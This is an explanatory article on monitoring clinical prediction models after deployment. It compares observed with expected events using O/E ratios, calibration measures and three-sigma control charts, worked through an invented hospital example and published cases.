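# Monitoring clinical prediction models after deployment by comparing predicted and observed events

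## Predicted risks, observed events and control charts

A clinical prediction model is a rule or algorithm that estimates the probability that a patient will have a particular health event within a set time, such as death within 30 days of admission or an unplanned return to hospital. It bases this estimate on facts about the patient, such as age, diagnosis and blood results. The model may be a regression equation with half a dozen predictors or a neural network. Hospitals use these estimates to decide whom to treat, whom to watch more closely and what to tell families.

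Developers commonly test a model once, before release, and not again. In *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models*, Jenkins, Martin and colleagues (2021) object that patients, diseases and health policy keep changing while the equation stays fixed, and that the label "validated" wrongly suggests the testing is over. With monitoring, the hospital keeps testing the model after deployment. In the simplest version, staff add up the predicted probabilities for a month's patients, count the events that happened, and investigate the model when the two totals differ by more than chance allows.

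### One patient and four hundred

If a model gives a patient a 45% risk of death, that patient's survival or death cannot show whether the prediction was right. *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals* (Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2025) explains that the 45% refers to the frequency of death among patients with the same predictor values, so two such patients can have different outcomes without invalidating the prediction. Adding another predictor puts the same patient in a different group with a different frequency, so there is no single true risk to compare the prediction with. *Outcome Indistinguishability* (2020) adds that nobody can establish from outcomes alone whether the patient had a probability between 0 and 1 or the outcome was already fixed as 0 or 1.

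Nobody can observe one person's event probability, but an analyst can compare predicted and observed frequencies across many people, as Riley, Archer and colleagues (2024) note in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)*. If 100 patients each have a predicted risk of 10% and 30 of them die, the observed frequency is three times the predicted one, which indicates a problem.

Take an invented model that predicts death within 30 days of admission, in a hospital that admits 400 patients a month. Each month 300 of them get a predicted risk of 1%, 80 get 10% and 20 get 45%. The expected events are the sum of the predicted probabilities:

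300 × 0.01 + 80 × 0.10 + 20 × 0.45 = 3 + 8 + 9 = 20 deaths.

With a predicted risk of 1% each, the 300 low-risk patients should have about three deaths a month on average, so a single death among them doesn't show that the model is wrong, though it may look like a blunder to the ward staff. If these risks are right, a month with no deaths would occur only about one time in twenty (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05).

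Passing a group check is rather weak evidence that a model's estimate for any one patient is reliable. Barreñada and colleagues trained 59,400 models to estimate the risk of cancer in the same 100 women with ovarian tumours, varying the modelling method, the measurements, the hospital that supplied the data and the random sample. Even with 10,000 patients in each training set, the middle 95% of the estimates for a single woman spanned 0.39 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. Yet the models' average performance in the whole group of women was much the same as when only the random sample varied. Two models can therefore both pass a monthly check of the group and still give very different risks for the same patient.

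### Measuring agreement and ranking

The O/E ratio divides observed events by expected events. If 26 of the invented hospital's patients die in a month when 20 deaths were expected, the ratio is 26/20 = 1.30, and the predicted risks were too low in total. With 14 deaths, the ratio is 0.70. When the event is death, the ratio is usually called the standardized mortality ratio (SMR). In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) tested ADNEX on 894 women. ADNEX estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. They counted 434 malignant tumours, while the model's probabilities added up to about 353, so the O/E ratio was 1.23.

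Calibration is the broader idea: agreement between predicted probabilities and the frequency with which events occur. The O/E ratio captures only the total. Two further numbers come from a logistic regression of the outcomes on the predictions, which works on the log-odds scale, where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)):

logit(probability of the event) = a + b × logit(predicted risk).

The analyst estimates the calibration intercept, a, with b fixed at 1. Zero is ideal, a positive value means the predicted risks are too low overall, and a negative value means they are too high. In the month with 26 deaths the intercept is 0.36, which is equivalent to multiplying every patient's predicted odds of death by about 1.43. The analyst then estimates a and b together to get the calibration slope, b. A slope of 1 means the spread of the risks is right. Below 1 the risks are too extreme (too high for high-risk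 patients, too low for low-risk ones), and above 1 they are not extreme enough.

The slope matters because errors in different risk groups can cancel out in the O/E ratio. For example, a month might have 6 deaths in the 1% group, 8 in the 10% group and 6 in the 45% group. The total is 20 and the O/E ratio is 1.00, yet low-risk patients died twice as often as predicted, and 30% of high-risk patients died instead of the predicted 45%. The slope is about 0.7. Riley and colleagues found nearly this pattern when they applied a model of 30-day mortality after a heart attack to 38,642 patients. The O/E ratio was 1.01, but the slope was 0.72 because the model overestimated risks above 20%. Their breast cancer example had the opposite problem, with a slope fairly close to 1, at 1.10, but an O/E ratio of 1.27.

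A calibration plot, which compares observed frequency with predicted risk across the whole range, would reveal both faults at once, but it needs many events. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, cite a suggested minimum of 200 patients with the event and 200 without it for a precise curve. With 20 deaths a month, the hypothetical hospital would take ten months to reach 200 deaths. This is a good practical reason to track a cruder measure every month and draw the curve less often.

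Discrimination is a separate property that describes how well the model ranks patients who have the event above those who do not. The usual measure is the AUC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, also known as the c-statistic). It equals the probability that a randomly chosen patient who had the event had a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen patient who did not, with ties counting as half. Random ranking gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1. If deaths in the invented hospital fall exactly as predicted, 20 patients die and 380 survive, which makes 7,600 possible pairs of one patient who died and one who survived. The model ranks the equivalent of 6,480 of these pairs correctly, so the AUC is 0.85.

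The Brier score reflects both calibration and discrimination. It is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, coded 1 for an event and 0 for none, so lower is better. A patient with a predicted risk of 10% has a squared difference of 0.81 if they die and 0.01 if they survive. Here are all the measures for three possible months at the invented hospital, and for the first month again with every predicted risk halved.

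| Deaths in the 1%, 10% and 45% groups | O/E ratio | Intercept | Slope | AUC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 8, 9 (as predicted) | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.0 | 0.85 | 0.038 |
| 4, 11, 11 | 1.30 | 0.36 | 1.0 | 0.85 | 0.047 |
| 6, 8, 6 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.7 | 0.76 | 0.044 |
| 3, 8, 9, predicted risks halved | 2.00 | 0.83 | 1.1 | 0.85 | 0.041 |

The Brier score is awkward for monitoring because it depends on how common the event is as well as on the model's accuracy. It may rise because the model has become worse or only because the patients that month were sicker. In the Brier column, the halved risks score better than the unaltered model does in the month with 26 deaths, even though they predict only half the observed deaths.

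### Good ranking, wrong probabilities

Halving every risk left the AUC at 0.85 because it did not change how patients were ranked. Van Calster and colleagues give a more extreme example in their 2024 guidance. If ADNEX's probabilities were divided by 100, the AUC would stay at 0.91, but even a woman at extremely high risk of cancer would seem not to need advanced surgery.

Choosing a model by AUC alone can mean choosing the one that most underestimates deaths, even when nobody has altered the models. Rodríguez-Lima, Garzón-Rodríguez and colleagues (2026), in *External validation of EuroSCORE II, additive EuroSCORE, and the STS predicted risk*, tested three widely used models that predict death after heart surgery at a hospital in Bogotá. On the 1,076 operations that all three models cover, the STS model ranked patients best (AUC 0.815) but underestimated deaths the most, with 2.72 times as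 many as expected. The additive EuroSCORE, the oldest of the three, had the lowest AUC (0.723), but its predicted total was the closest, with 1.30 times as many deaths as expected.

Models can also overestimate risk. In *Assessing calibration and bias of a deployed machine learning malnutrition prediction model*, Liou, Scott and colleagues (2024) examined a model already in daily use at the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York. Its AUC was 0.81, but its calibration intercept was −1.17, which indicates that it markedly overestimated risk. The overestimate was worse for women (−1.49) than for men (−0.88), a difference that a single hospital-wide figure would not show.

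Wrong probabilities matter most when a doctor acts on predicted risks above a threshold. The 2019 paper by Van Calster and colleagues compares two British models of ten-year cardiovascular risk with almost equal AUCs, 0.771 for QRISK2 and 0.776 for NICE Framingham. QRISK2 was well calibrated, but NICE Framingham overestimated risk. At the traditional treatment threshold of 20%, QRISK2 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, and NICE Framingham would select 206.

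### The control chart

Even when the invented model works exactly as designed, 17 patients may die in one month and 24 in the next. Investigating every departure from 20 would take too much of a hospital's time, so it needs a rule for which ones to ignore. The standard tool is the control chart. According to the history in *Bridging the Silos*, the engineer and statistician Walter Shewhart developed it in the 1920s and 1930s while helping Western Electric make better telephone hardware.

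A control chart plots a statistic over time, such as the monthly O/E ratio. A horizontal centre line marks the value expected if nothing has changed, which is 1 for the O/E ratio. The control limits are lines above and below it, usually three sigma away, where sigma is the standard deviation the statistic would have if nothing had changed. A point outside the limits raises a flag about the model, which is separate from any alerts the model sends about patients.

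Users of these charts distinguish common-cause variation, the ordinary scatter of a stable process, from special-cause variation, which comes from a change in the process itself. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* (Feng, Phillips and colleagues, 2022) applies this distinction to prediction models, using a hypothetical algorithm that forecasts dangerously low blood pressure. Some of its forecasts will always be wrong because blood pressure fluctuates, which is common-cause variation. If the hospital adopts new guidelines for treating low blood pressure, they change the relationship between a patient's medication history and later blood pressure. The algorithm's errors then increase for an identifiable reason, which is special-cause variation. Such changes in patients, data, care or outcomes are called drift.

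No control limit perfectly separates chance variation from real change. A flag raised when nothing relevant has changed is a false alarm, and the time between a real change and the first flag is the delay. Both can be measured by the average run length, which is the average number of points plotted before a flag. Anhøj and Wentzel-Larsen (2018) give the textbook figures in *Sense and sensibility*. If the points follow a normal distribution and nothing has changed, each has a 0.0027 chance of falling outside three-sigma limits, so the average run length is 1/0.0027, or about 370 points. On a monthly chart, that is one false alarm every 31 years on average. After a lasting shift of three sigma, the average run length drops to 2 points.

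The two-month delay applies to a large shift. For the invented hospital, sigma is about 3.9 deaths a month, so a three-sigma shift is a rise from 20 deaths a month to nearly 32. By the same normal-curve arithmetic, a chart would take 44 months on average to flag a lasting rise of one sigma, or about four extra deaths a month. Narrower limits would shorten the delay but cause more false alarms, and no chart can eliminate both.

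A flag on a control chart is informative. Anhøj and Wentzel-Larsen simulated charts of ten points and found that at least one point crossed a three-sigma limit 28 times as often when the process had shifted by two sigma as when it had not. They caution that sudden, lasting shifts in normally distributed data may never happen in real life, and that slow trends, waves and single outliers are more common in their own hospital work.

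### Which side is under test

Hospitals adopted these charts from manufacturing and for decades used them to monitor their own performance. They compared observed deaths with the number expected by a prediction model, and a high ratio of observed to expected deaths counted against the hospital. *Risk-Adjusted Mortality* describes this ratio as a widely accepted sign of the quality of care, one that the American public insurer Medicare planned to build into hospital payments. Feng and colleagues propose using the same tools to monitor the prediction model. The calculation is the same for both purposes, so a gap between observed and expected deaths can be interpreted as evidence about the hospital's care or about the model's accuracy.

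An English intensive care unit shows how hard it is to explain a gap between predicted and observed deaths. In *Process monitoring in intensive care*, Cockings, Cook and Iqbal (2006) compared deaths in their unit in Reading with the predictions of a national mortality model. The model predicted that 33.5% of patients would die and 26% did, a standardised mortality ratio (SMR) of 0.78. Units across the country had an SMR of 1.11 with the same model. Reading may have given better care, but the researchers also suggest that the model may have generalised imperfectly and that data collection and case mix (patients' risks and characteristics) may have differed. They conclude that several causes probably combined. Rodríguez-Lima and colleagues similarly cannot separate the effect of altitude in Bogotá from the effects of case mix, urgency and local care.

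A falling ratio of observed to predicted events can reflect both better care and a less accurate model. *Cardiac surgery in older patients*, an analysis of a complete national series from 2002 to 2016, reports that the average predicted risk of death for patients in their seventies rose from 7.9% to 10.6% while their actual mortality fell from 5.1% to 3.0%. The ratio of observed to predicted deaths fell from about 0.65 to 0.28. This suggests that surgeons' results improved greatly, but it also means that by the end the model, the original EuroSCORE, was overstating these patients' average risk more than threefold. The model probably became less accurate because surgery improved.

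## Preparing the data for a fair comparison

An O/E ratio is fair only if the deaths it counts are the ones its predicted probabilities refer to. A hospital can break that match by using the wrong score, changing the source of its death data or counting deaths too early, and any of these can move the ratio as much as a real fault in the model would. It is best to write down the rules for all three before plotting the first point, because it is tempting to adjust them after a bad month.

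### Which prediction counts

The invented model scores each patient once, at admission, but many hospital models score the same patient repeatedly. Epic, a supplier of electronic health records, sells a model for sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) that rescores every patient every 15 minutes. Adding up all the scores would inflate the expected count, because a patient with ten predictions of 10% would contribute one whole expected death.

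Using each patient's highest score is a subtler mistake, because it can make a well-calibrated model seem to overestimate risk. Suppose the invented model ran again on day two, still predicting death within 30 days of admission. Of the 80 patients who started at 10%, 40 rise to 15% and 40 fall to 5%. Each day's predictions add up to 8 deaths, but the highest scores add up to 40 × 0.15 + 40 × 0.10 = 10. If 8 patients die, the group's O/E ratio is 0.80 instead of 1.

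Using the highest score from each stay can also overstate a model's discrimination. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested Epic's model on 31,951 hospital stays around Boston, 1,049 of them with sepsis. The AUC was 0.86 with the highest score from each stay, but 0.62 when they checked hour by hour whether sepsis followed within eight hours. For patients with sepsis, the first method used only the eight hours before onset, so it ignored any earlier false alerts. Patients without sepsis also tended to leave within hours, which gave the model little time to raise a false alert. The gap was smaller in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, where Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) found an AUC of 0.89 per visit and 0.84 per prediction for a version trained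 on their own hospitals' data.

The simplest remedy is to fix a time, often called a landmark, and use only the score from that time. *Learning a patient world model for health system simulation in intensive care* (2026) evaluates predictions of death made at hospital admission, at admission to intensive care and 24 hours later. The 24-hour evaluation includes only patients still in the unit. Patients who die or leave before the landmark count toward neither the observed nor the expected total.

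The hospital should also store each score as the ward saw it, because scores recalculated from the finished record may use information that was added later. A nurse may measure a blood pressure at 9:00 and enter it at 11:00, so a model running at 10:00 could not have used it. For this reason, *A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare* (Yan, Guo and colleagues, 2025) recommends using the time of entry.

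Some risk scores are not probabilities, so they cannot be added up to give an expected number of events. Epic's sepsis score runs from 0 to 100, but Dutta and colleagues point out that a score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk. A hospital would first have to convert such scores into probabilities using its own patients' outcomes.

### Which outcome, and from which record

Dutta and colleagues applied three standard definitions of sepsis to the same 198,494 hospital visits. Of these, 5,832 (2.9%) met the research definition, Sepsis-3, 3,881 (2.0%) met the definition that American public health authorities use for surveillance, and 2,366 (1.2%) met one based on a national quality measure. If a model's probabilities were exactly right for Sepsis-3, switching to the quality-measure definition would cut its O/E ratio from 1.00 to 0.41 without any change in the patients or the model. The mismatch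 would not show up in the AUC, which in this study was highest, at 0.94, for the quality-measure definition, although the developers had trained the model on Sepsis-3. The analyst should therefore count events by the definition used to build the model.

Death is easier to define, but a hospital's own records can miss people who die at home. England's official hospital mortality ratio, the Summary Hospital-level Mortality Indicator (SHMI), covers deaths in hospital or within 30 days of discharge. NHS England's statisticians find these deaths by linking hospital records to the national register of deaths, according to the *Summary Hospital-level Mortality Indicator (SHMI) Statement of Administrative Sources*.

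Incomplete records can distort the expected total too. QOSHE's *Norfolk hospital disputes data* (2026) reports that the Queen Elizabeth Hospital in King's Lynn had about 1,600 deaths against 1,255 predicted, a ratio of roughly 1.27. The hospital's medical director said a backlog in coding diagnoses had made patients look less complex than they were. The article does not establish how much of the excess this explains. A bedside model has a similar weakness if diagnoses are missing when it runs.

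### Waiting until the outcomes are complete

Suppose the invented hospital admits its 400 patients in four groups of 100, one group each Monday for four weeks. The model predicts 5 deaths in each group, and 5 patients die, 2 in the first week after admission and 1 in each of the next three weeks. An analyst counts the deaths too early, at the end of the fourth week.

| Group admitted in | Expected deaths within 30 days | Weeks of follow-up so far | Deaths counted | Deaths still to come |
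|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| Week 2 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Week 3 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Week 4 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Total | 20 | | 14 | 6 |

The O/E ratio is 14/20 = 0.70, so the model appears to overestimate risk, but three weeks later the ratio will be 1.00. The early count can also hide a real problem. If deaths had risen by 30%, to 26, the same timing would give about 18 deaths by the end of week four and a reassuring ratio of 0.91.

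The safest course is to wait until follow-up is complete and deaths have been registered before plotting a month's results. A patient admitted on 31 January completes 30 days on 2 March, and registering a death takes more time, so the January point is best plotted around mid-March. Official statistics take longer. *Summary Hospital-level Mortality Indicator (SHMI), Deaths associated with hospitalisation* (2025) gives 9 October 2025 as the release date for figures running to the end of May.

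A hospital that cannot wait for the full outcome window can shorten it, provided it does so for both predicted and observed events. If the invented model also gave risks of death at one, two and three weeks, the analyst could divide the 14 observed deaths by the 14 expected so far and get 1.00. Feng and colleagues suggest checking how well a 30-day model predicts five-day survival, as an early warning, and asking developers to supply predictions for both time points. A shorter window would miss a change that affects only later deaths.

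Another option is to chart each death on the day it happens. Grigg (2018), in *The STRAND Chart*, warns that this puts patients in order of death rather than treatment, which can hide a cluster of deaths among patients treated at about the same time. She describes a chart that avoids this problem because it is redrawn in treatment order after each death, with everyone still within the window counted as a survivor. That assumption understates deaths, so an excess deserves attention at once, but an apparent improvement can't be confirmed until the window closes.

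### Transfers, other causes of death and missing patients

CHKS's *SHMI is a good starting point* explains that the SHMI attributes a death after a transfer to the last general acute hospital organisation that treated the patient. That may suit a comparison of hospitals, but a test of a model should match each death to the prediction for that patient, wherever the patient died. If the invented hospital dropped deaths that followed a transfer but kept those patients' predictions, its O/E ratio would fall even though neither the outcomes nor the predictions had changed.

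The invented model predicts death from any cause, so a patient admitted with pneumonia who dies in a car crash within 30 days still counts. Other outcomes need more care because death can prevent them. In *Learning a patient world model*, follow-up for readmission starts when a patient leaves hospital alive and stops at death. If a readmission model built on that rule gives 1,000 patients risks that add up to 150, and 150 of them are readmitted, the ratio of observed to expected readmissions is correctly 1.00. Now suppose 40 of the other patients, with an average predicted risk of 40%, die before they can be readmitted. An analyst who deletes those 40 removes 16 expected readmissions and raises the ratio to 150/134 = 1.12.

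Counting all untraceable patients as survivors is a common cause of a false fall in observed deaths. NHS England's *SHMI in and outside hospital deaths contextual indicator* (2024) reports that Wirral University Teaching Hospital submitted almost all its records for April to July 2024 without patients' NHS numbers. This weakened the link to the death register and may have left deaths after discharge uncounted. The statisticians discovered the problem only after publication.

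If the invented hospital could not trace 40 of its 400 patients, and those 40 had the usual mix of risks, it would miss 2 of 20 deaths and report a ratio of observed to expected deaths of 0.90. Removing the 40 from both totals would return the ratio to 18/18, or 1.00. This works only if untraced patients die about as often as the model predicts, so the hospital should report the proportion of patients it cannot trace beside each ratio.

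### Periods and baselines

Longer periods give steadier O/E ratios but reveal changes later. With the invented hospital's usual patients and a correct model, the standard deviation of the O/E ratio is about 0.39 for a week, 0.19 for a month and 0.11 for a quarter, so a weekly chart would fluctuate a lot by chance. Whatever the period, the analyst should group patients by the date of the prediction, not the date of death. Otherwise, some deaths among patients with January predictions would be divided by the number of deaths expected among February's patients.

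Calendar months are easy to explain and to match with events such as a software upgrade, but the ratio is less certain in a quiet month than in a busy one. Blocks of 400 consecutive patients make the ratios more equally certain, and blocks with 20 expected deaths do this better when the mix of risks varies. But a block can span the date of a change, and a small unit may take most of a year to fill one. Months are probably the better choice for a hospital with fairly steady admissions.

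Results from overlapping periods need careful interpretation. At the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto, Yan and colleagues recalculate their measures of change in inputs and predictions every night, using data from the previous month. Successive results share nearly all their patients, so five bad nights in a row are much weaker evidence of a problem than five bad months.

The baseline is the O/E ratio that the hospital treats as normal. A model may miss the ideal ratio of 1 from its first day in a new hospital. If its ratio starts at 1.15, the hospital can compare later ratios with 1 to check whether the probabilities are right, and with 1.15 to check whether anything has changed. A hospital that accepts 1.15 as normal without correcting the model is ignoring the fact that it predicts too few events.

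A silent trial is a good source for a local baseline. The model runs on real patients, but nobody sees its predictions, so the predictions cannot change treatment. Yan and colleagues set the trial's length by how common the outcome is and how long it takes to appear. At the invented hospital, three months would include only about 60 deaths, too few to distinguish 1.15 from 1 with confidence. A full year would include more deaths and cover both winter and summer.

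The baseline should stay fixed once it is chosen. If the ratio rose by 2% each month, comparing each month with the previous one would show only that small rise, even though the ratio would have risen by about 60% after two years.

### Control Tower at Mayo Clinic

Some hospitals monitor a model without collecting its outcomes. *Considerations for Quality Control Monitoring of Machine Learning Models in Clinical Practice* (Faust, 2024) describes one such case, Control Tower, a system that Mayo Clinic introduced in 2018 at two hospitals in Rochester, Minnesota. Control Tower estimates which inpatients need palliative care (relief of the symptoms and distress of serious illness) by predicting whether they will have a palliative care consultation. Its model uses 126 features, such as laboratory results, vital signs and medical history, and the system calls the model about 80,000 times a day.

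The team had meant to record which patients actually received palliative care. That required a separate data pipeline, which was not ready when a clinical trial of the model began recruiting, and other work then took priority. So the team built a monitoring application that compares recent inputs and scores with the data used to train the model. Its five screens cover:

- the distribution of predicted probabilities on each of the past 14 days
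- the recent values of each feature, with its importance to the model
- the history of each feature since deployment
- the proportion of missing values
- the number of calls per day, where a zero probably means that something has broken

Four people take monthly turns checking the application on Mondays and Thursdays. The Monday check catches weekend failures, and the Thursday check leaves time for repairs before the next weekend. Each check takes five to ten minutes if nothing is wrong. If something is wrong, ward staff can see from a four-stage colour code whether they can rely on the scores.

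The history screen turns a feature red when a statistical test finds a change from the training data at a P value of 0.05. With one test on each of 126 features, about six would turn red by chance even if nothing had changed, so people still have to judge which ones matter. The importance rankings help with this.

Faust also published a sample of 14 entries from the error log, dated August 2019 to May 2023. Most concern computing rather than medicine. One morning in August 2019, every message failed between 1:45 and 6:00 while a database refreshed. That November, a server rebooted on a schedule that nobody had given the team. Later, errors followed an upgrade of the electronic record, and a certificate update disrupted a server. In November 2022, a reorganisation of the stored diagnosis codes broke one of the model's queries.

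One entry concerns troponin, a blood test for damage to the heart muscle. The team noticed an apparent gradual fall in troponin tests. The hospital had adopted a new laboratory code that was absent from the training data, so the model could no longer use some of the results. The team fixed this by linking the new code to the old feature. According to the log for 30 July 2021, the repair then shifted the model's scores, so a change in a chart of scores can result from a correction to the data.

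### What inputs and scores can reveal

The troponin case shows where monitoring without outcomes works best. The fault was visible in the inputs, so the team could repair it without waiting for patient outcomes. They could easily have missed it in outcome figures, since one damaged feature among 126 may barely change the total. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* similarly argues that in radiology, performance measures alone often fail to reveal a change in inputs, and that hospitals should monitor both.

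Inputs can change without making the predictions less accurate. Suppose the invented hospital starts taking sicker patients. In one month, 280 patients have a 1% risk of death, 80 have a 10% risk and 40 have a 45% risk. Expected deaths rise from 20 to about 29. Charts of inputs and scores would show an obvious shift, but if about 29 patients die, the model is still working properly.

The reverse case is more dangerous. If the usual patients arrive with the usual features and scores but 26 die instead of 20, every chart of inputs and scores looks normal. Guan, Bates and Zhou (2025), in *Keeping Medical AI Healthy*, call this concept shift, meaning that the relationship between features and outcomes changes even if the features do not. Detecting such a change requires outcome data, however much input data is available.

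Tracking changes in feature importance does not solve this problem. Feng and colleagues point out that the usual importance measures describe how the existing model uses its inputs, so a feature can appear to gain importance while becoming a worse guide to the outcome. Control Tower's record has the same limitation. Its average predicted probability rose by only 0.005% a day, which Faust reasonably calls stable, but that does not show that the predictions were accurate.

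The hypothetical hospital can check January's inputs and scores during January, so it can detect a broken laboratory feed before the O/E ratio is available in mid-March. But if deaths rise while patients' recorded features look the same as before, the hospital won't be able to detect the change until it has that ratio.

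## Setting three-sigma limits on observed and expected events

When a month's outcomes are complete, the analyst must decide whether to investigate the gap between observed and expected deaths. The three-sigma rule compares this gap with the scatter expected if the predictions were correct. The analyst can calculate that scatter from the predictions alone, so the hospital can use the rule from the first month, without past data.

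### Calculating sigma from the predictions

Take one patient with a predicted risk p, and code the outcome as 1 for death and 0 for survival. If the prediction is right, the outcome averages p over many such patients. It is 1 − p above that average with probability p, and p below it with probability 1 − p. The variance, which is the average squared distance from the average, is therefore

p × (1 − p)² + (1 − p) × p² = p(1 − p).

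If patients' outcomes are independent, their variances add up. With O for the observed deaths, the calculation for a month is:

- E = sum of p
- V = sum of p(1 − p)
- sigma = √V
- z = (O − E) / sigma

The hospital flags the model when z is above 3 or below −3. For the invented model, the sums are as follows.

| Predicted risk | Patients | Expected deaths | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 3 | 300 × 0.01 × 0.99 = 2.97 |
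| 10% | 80 | 8 | 80 × 0.10 × 0.90 = 7.20 |
| 45% | 20 | 9 | 20 × 0.45 × 0.55 = 4.95 |
| Total | 400 | 20 | 15.12 |

Sigma is √15.12, or about 3.9 deaths, so the limits are 8.3 and 31.7 deaths. Because deaths are whole numbers, a month is flagged if it has 8 or fewer deaths, or 32 or more. As O/E ratios, the limits are 0.42 and 1.58. A month with 26 deaths is within the limits, with a z of only 1.5, though its O/E ratio of 1.30 may sound alarming.

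A risk-adjusted p chart graphs the same test. It plots the proportion of patients who died each month, with limits around the expected proportion. Here the expected proportion is 5% and the limits are 2.1% and 7.9%. The analyst recalculates the centre and the limits every month from that month's patients. In the earlier example of a month with sicker patients, expected deaths are 28.8 and sigma is 4.5, so 32 deaths give a z of 0.7, and it would take 43 to exceed the upper limit.

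The meaning of z's sign depends on which outcome the analyst counts. Trauma researchers often count survivors, as in *Ten year maturation period in a level-I trauma center*, where a negative z means that fewer patients survived than predicted.

Using the average risk of 5% for everyone, instead of summing the variance patient by patient, makes the limits too wide whenever patients' risks differ. The variance is then 400 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 19 and sigma is 4.4, so the hospital flags the model only at 6 or fewer deaths or at 34 or more. The excess variance is the sum of the squared differences between each patient's risk and the average. Here it is 3.88, of which the 20 high-risk patients account for 3.2.

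The shortcut's upper limit is two deaths higher, which can more than double the average wait for a flag. Suppose every patient's true risk rises by a quarter while the model keeps predicting the old risks. Deaths now average 25 a month, with a standard deviation of 4.2. The probability of 32 or more deaths in a given month is about 6.3%, so the first flag comes after 16 months on average. With the shortcut, the monthly probability of a flag is 2.4% and the average wait is 41 months.

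Larger errors show up much sooner. If someone halved all the model's predictions by mistake, expected deaths would fall to 10 and sigma to 3.0, and 19 deaths would trigger a flag. With the usual patients, deaths would reach that number in nearly two months out of three.

### What has to be true for the limits to be right

The limits are accurate if the predicted probabilities are correct, patients' outcomes are independent and there are enough events for the monthly count to follow a normal curve. The hospital uses the limits to detect incorrect probabilities, but a z beyond 3 is evidence only that at least one of these three conditions is false.

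The predicted probabilities need to be correct because they determine both the centre of the chart and the width of its limits. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists the z test as suitable when the data are normal and the variance is known. Here the analyst knows the variance only if the model is right. If every patient in the invented hospital really had a 5% risk, but the model assigned them different risks averaging 5%, the expected total of 20 would be correct but the true sigma would be 4.4. Limits based on the model's sigma of 3.9 would be too narrow, so the hospital would get extra flags even though the expected total was correct.

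Patients' outcomes are not independent when something affects many patients at once, such as an influenza outbreak, a heatwave or a shortage of nurses. The 400 patients form 79,800 pairs, so even a correlation of 0.001 between the outcomes in every pair would raise the variance from 15.1 to about 19.2.

Results from adjacent months can also be similar, which is called autocorrelation. Moran and Solomon (2013), in *Statistical process control of mortality series*, looked for autocorrelation and seasonal cycles in monthly death rates in Australian and New Zealand intensive care units from 1995 to 2009. They note that control charts assume independent observations and that earlier work had linked autocorrelation with more false alarms. A hospital whose model ignores the season is therefore likely to see clusters of flags in winter.

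The normal curve only approximates the distribution of death counts, which is slightly lopsided. When the invented model is right, a month with 32 or more deaths is about four times as likely as one with 8 or fewer, although both limits are equally far from 20. An analyst can avoid the approximation by calculating the probability of each possible count. *Case-mix and the use of control charts in monitoring mortality rates* took its 99.9% probability limits for New York heart surgery from 1994 to 2003 directly from the binomial distribution. When patients differ in risk, a short program can build up the exact distribution by adding one patient at a time. The exact calculation improves the limits only modestly at 20 expected deaths, but it is essential when the expected number is very small.

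### Why three

According to Wheeler and Neave (2015), Shewhart chose three-sigma limits because they seemed to be "an acceptable economic value"; the choice "did not stem from any specific mathematical computation". No limit avoids both false alarms and missed changes, so he wanted the one that minimized their combined cost.

Whatever the shape of the distribution, no more than one-ninth of points can lie more than three standard deviations from the mean, and for a normal distribution the proportion is 0.27%. This explains why three sigma is a sensible distance even for data that are far from normal, but the same reasoning would also justify 2.8 or 3.2. Three was chosen because of experience in factories, where a false alarm wasted an engineer's time and a missed fault meant defective equipment.

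In a hospital, checking a flag may take an analyst a few days, while a missed fault may mean a year of treatment decisions based on wrong risks. The best balance between false alarms and missed faults seems unlikely to be the same as for telephone parts, and a hospital could reasonably choose narrower limits. The table compares the choices for the invented model.

| Limits | Flag at or below | Flag at or above | Monthly chance of a flag if risks rise by a quarter | Average wait |
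|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three sigma | 8 deaths | 32 deaths | 6.3% | 16 months |
| Three sigma, everyone at 5% | 6 deaths | 34 deaths | 2.4% | 41 months |
| Two sigma | 12 deaths | 28 deaths | 27% | 4 months |

Two-sigma limits cut the wait by three-quarters, at the price of a false alarm about every year and a half.

*What are outliers?*, from HQIP, the partnership that commissions national audits of hospital care in England and Wales, defines a result more than two standard deviations from the expected one as an "alert" and a result more than three away as an "alarm". The same two limits would suit a prediction model. The analyst could spend an hour checking the data feed and the outcome records after an alert, and do a full investigation only after an alarm.

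The Department of Health used the same two thresholds in earlier guidance and warned that a statistically significant difference may not matter clinically if it comes from a large number of patients. Suppose a health system used the invented model for 40,000 similar patients a month. It would expect 2,000 deaths, with a sigma of 39. It would flag the model at an O/E ratio of 1.06, even though few doctors would change a decision because a predicted risk of 10% was really 10.6%.

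Dolin and colleagues propose a test that deals with this. The hospital first decides, on clinical grounds, how much loss of performance it can tolerate, and then flags the model only when the evidence shows a larger loss. This would be a mistake for a small hospital, because its three-sigma limits already let too much loss go unflagged.

### Five low blocks in Reading

Patients in the intensive care unit in Reading died less often than a national model predicted, so the centre line of the unit's control chart was wrong from the start. Cockings and colleagues followed 589 adults admitted between January 2003 and June 2004. The model, UK APACHE II, estimates the probability of death in hospital from information that includes measurements in the first 24 hours of intensive care. The researchers divided the patients into blocks of 30 in order of admission and drew a risk-adjusted p chart with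 two-sigma limits.

Five blocks (the third, fourth, eighth, tenth and fifteenth) fell below the lower limit. With about 20 blocks, only one would be expected to fall outside either limit by chance. When the researchers grouped the same patients by month, three months (March 2003, October 2003 and February 2004) fell below the lower limit.

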